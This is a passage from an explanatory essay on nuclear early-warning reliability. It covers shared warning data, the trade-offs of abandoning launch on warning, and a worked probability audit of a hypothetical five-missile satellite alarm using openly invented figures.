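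For that reason, sensors under its own control would have protected Russia better. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that paying to launch seven satellites Russia had already built would cost about $200 million, and sending filtered US data down a telephone line about $5 million over five years. A joint research project, which the United States cancelled in March 1999, could also have tested polarising filters, which might cut the reflected sunlight that satellites register as missiles. Hayes proposes the cheaper step of having nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures, so that each would know what evidence the others need before they believe an alarm.

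### Giving up launch on warning

All these measures have to fit into a few minutes as long as leaders expect to fire before the warheads land. If they no longer expected to do so, they could wait for radar, for reports of explosions and for an answer from the other government. Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026) reports that some US and Russian forces still have launch-on-warning status. It cites an estimate of 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert aboard ballistic missiles. The estimate does not separate missiles in silos from those on submarines, which can wait to fire.

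Some Russian analysts oppose this change because they think it would weaken deterrence, since an enemy may be tempted to attack missiles that are certain to still be in their silos. Supporters reply that submarines at sea can retaliate anyway, and that an attacker could never be sure the silo missiles would still be there.

The reply is stronger when more of a state's warheads would survive an attack. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea, and an attack would destroy 90% of the silos. If the state waits, it would still have 840 warheads, more than enough to deter almost anyone. A state with 400 in silos and 40 at sea would have only 80 left. The reply is therefore strong for the United States, weaker for Russia, and weakest for a country that doubts whether its submarines can hide.

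States could also take the smaller step of requiring evidence from more independent sensors before launching, which is how Barrett distinguishes launch under attack from launch on warning. This would prevent some mistaken launches, but leaders would still have to decide before impact. Removing warheads from missiles would give them much more time, but in a crisis the first side to start putting the warheads back would look as if it were preparing to strike.

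A country that fully gives up launch on warning would lose the missiles that a real attack destroys. It would also need a command system that works after the first explosions. An exercise can test this by simulating the loss of the president, the capital and half the communication links, then checking whether a successor can still send an order to the submarines. If the order does not arrive, leaders will have good reason to return to launch on warning in a crisis, whatever their official policy.

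### A worked audit: five missiles and no radar contact

Suppose a satellite reports five missiles rising from an enemy's silos during a crisis, and no radar has detected them. The questions below start with quick checks for faults and end with the enemy's likely strategy, because judging that strategy takes the most guesswork.

| Question | Answer that lowers belief | Answer that raises belief |
|---|---|---|
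| 1. Does the satellite's own data, received by a separate line, show the launches? | It shows nothing, or a test is running | It shows the same five heat sources |
| 2. Is the Sun in line with the satellite and the missile field? | Yes, as in 1983 | No |
| 3. What does a second satellite at another angle show? | Nothing, despite a clear view | Five sources climbing from the same places |
| 4. Has anyone announced a launch that fits? | Yes, and the tracks match the notice | No |
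| 5. Could a radar have detected the missiles by now, and is it working? | Yes, and its screen is empty | None while the screen is empty; before the missiles come into view, this changes nothing |
| 6. Would this enemy begin a war with five missiles? | No plausible purpose | They could blind the radars or kill the leadership |

For question 5, operators can check that the radar is tracking a satellite whose orbit they know, which tests everything from the antenna to the screen. The list omits the number of reports because five launches reported by one satellite don't count as five independent confirmations.

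The next table starts from the 50% that a satellite alarm gives in the crisis example and shows how one set of answers changes it. The percentages are invented, and each assumes the answers above it.

| Answer | Chance in a real attack | Chance in a false alarm | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite's own data show five sources | 99% | 60% | 62% |
| The Sun is not in line | 98% | 60% | 73% |
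| A second satellite shows them too | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| Nobody has announced a launch | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Radar screen empty, missiles still below its horizon | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Radar screen empty, missiles should now be in view | 5% | 100% | 59% |
| Only five missiles | 20% | 100% | 22% |

On these numbers, the Sun is in line in 2% of real attacks and 40% of such false alarms. If it had been in line, the probability of a real attack would have fallen from 62% to 8% at the second question. Checking the Sun's position takes seconds, but Petrov's crew had no reason to do it because the designers had not foreseen the problem.

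The final 22% is below every launch threshold calculated earlier, but easily high enough to justify a call to the other capital. On a calm day, the same answers would give about 3% before the radar result and 0.03% after it. If the five missiles came from a submarine close to the coast, the radar result might arrive too late to use. The leader would then have to decide with the probability still at 97%, which is below a threshold of 99% but above one of 83%.
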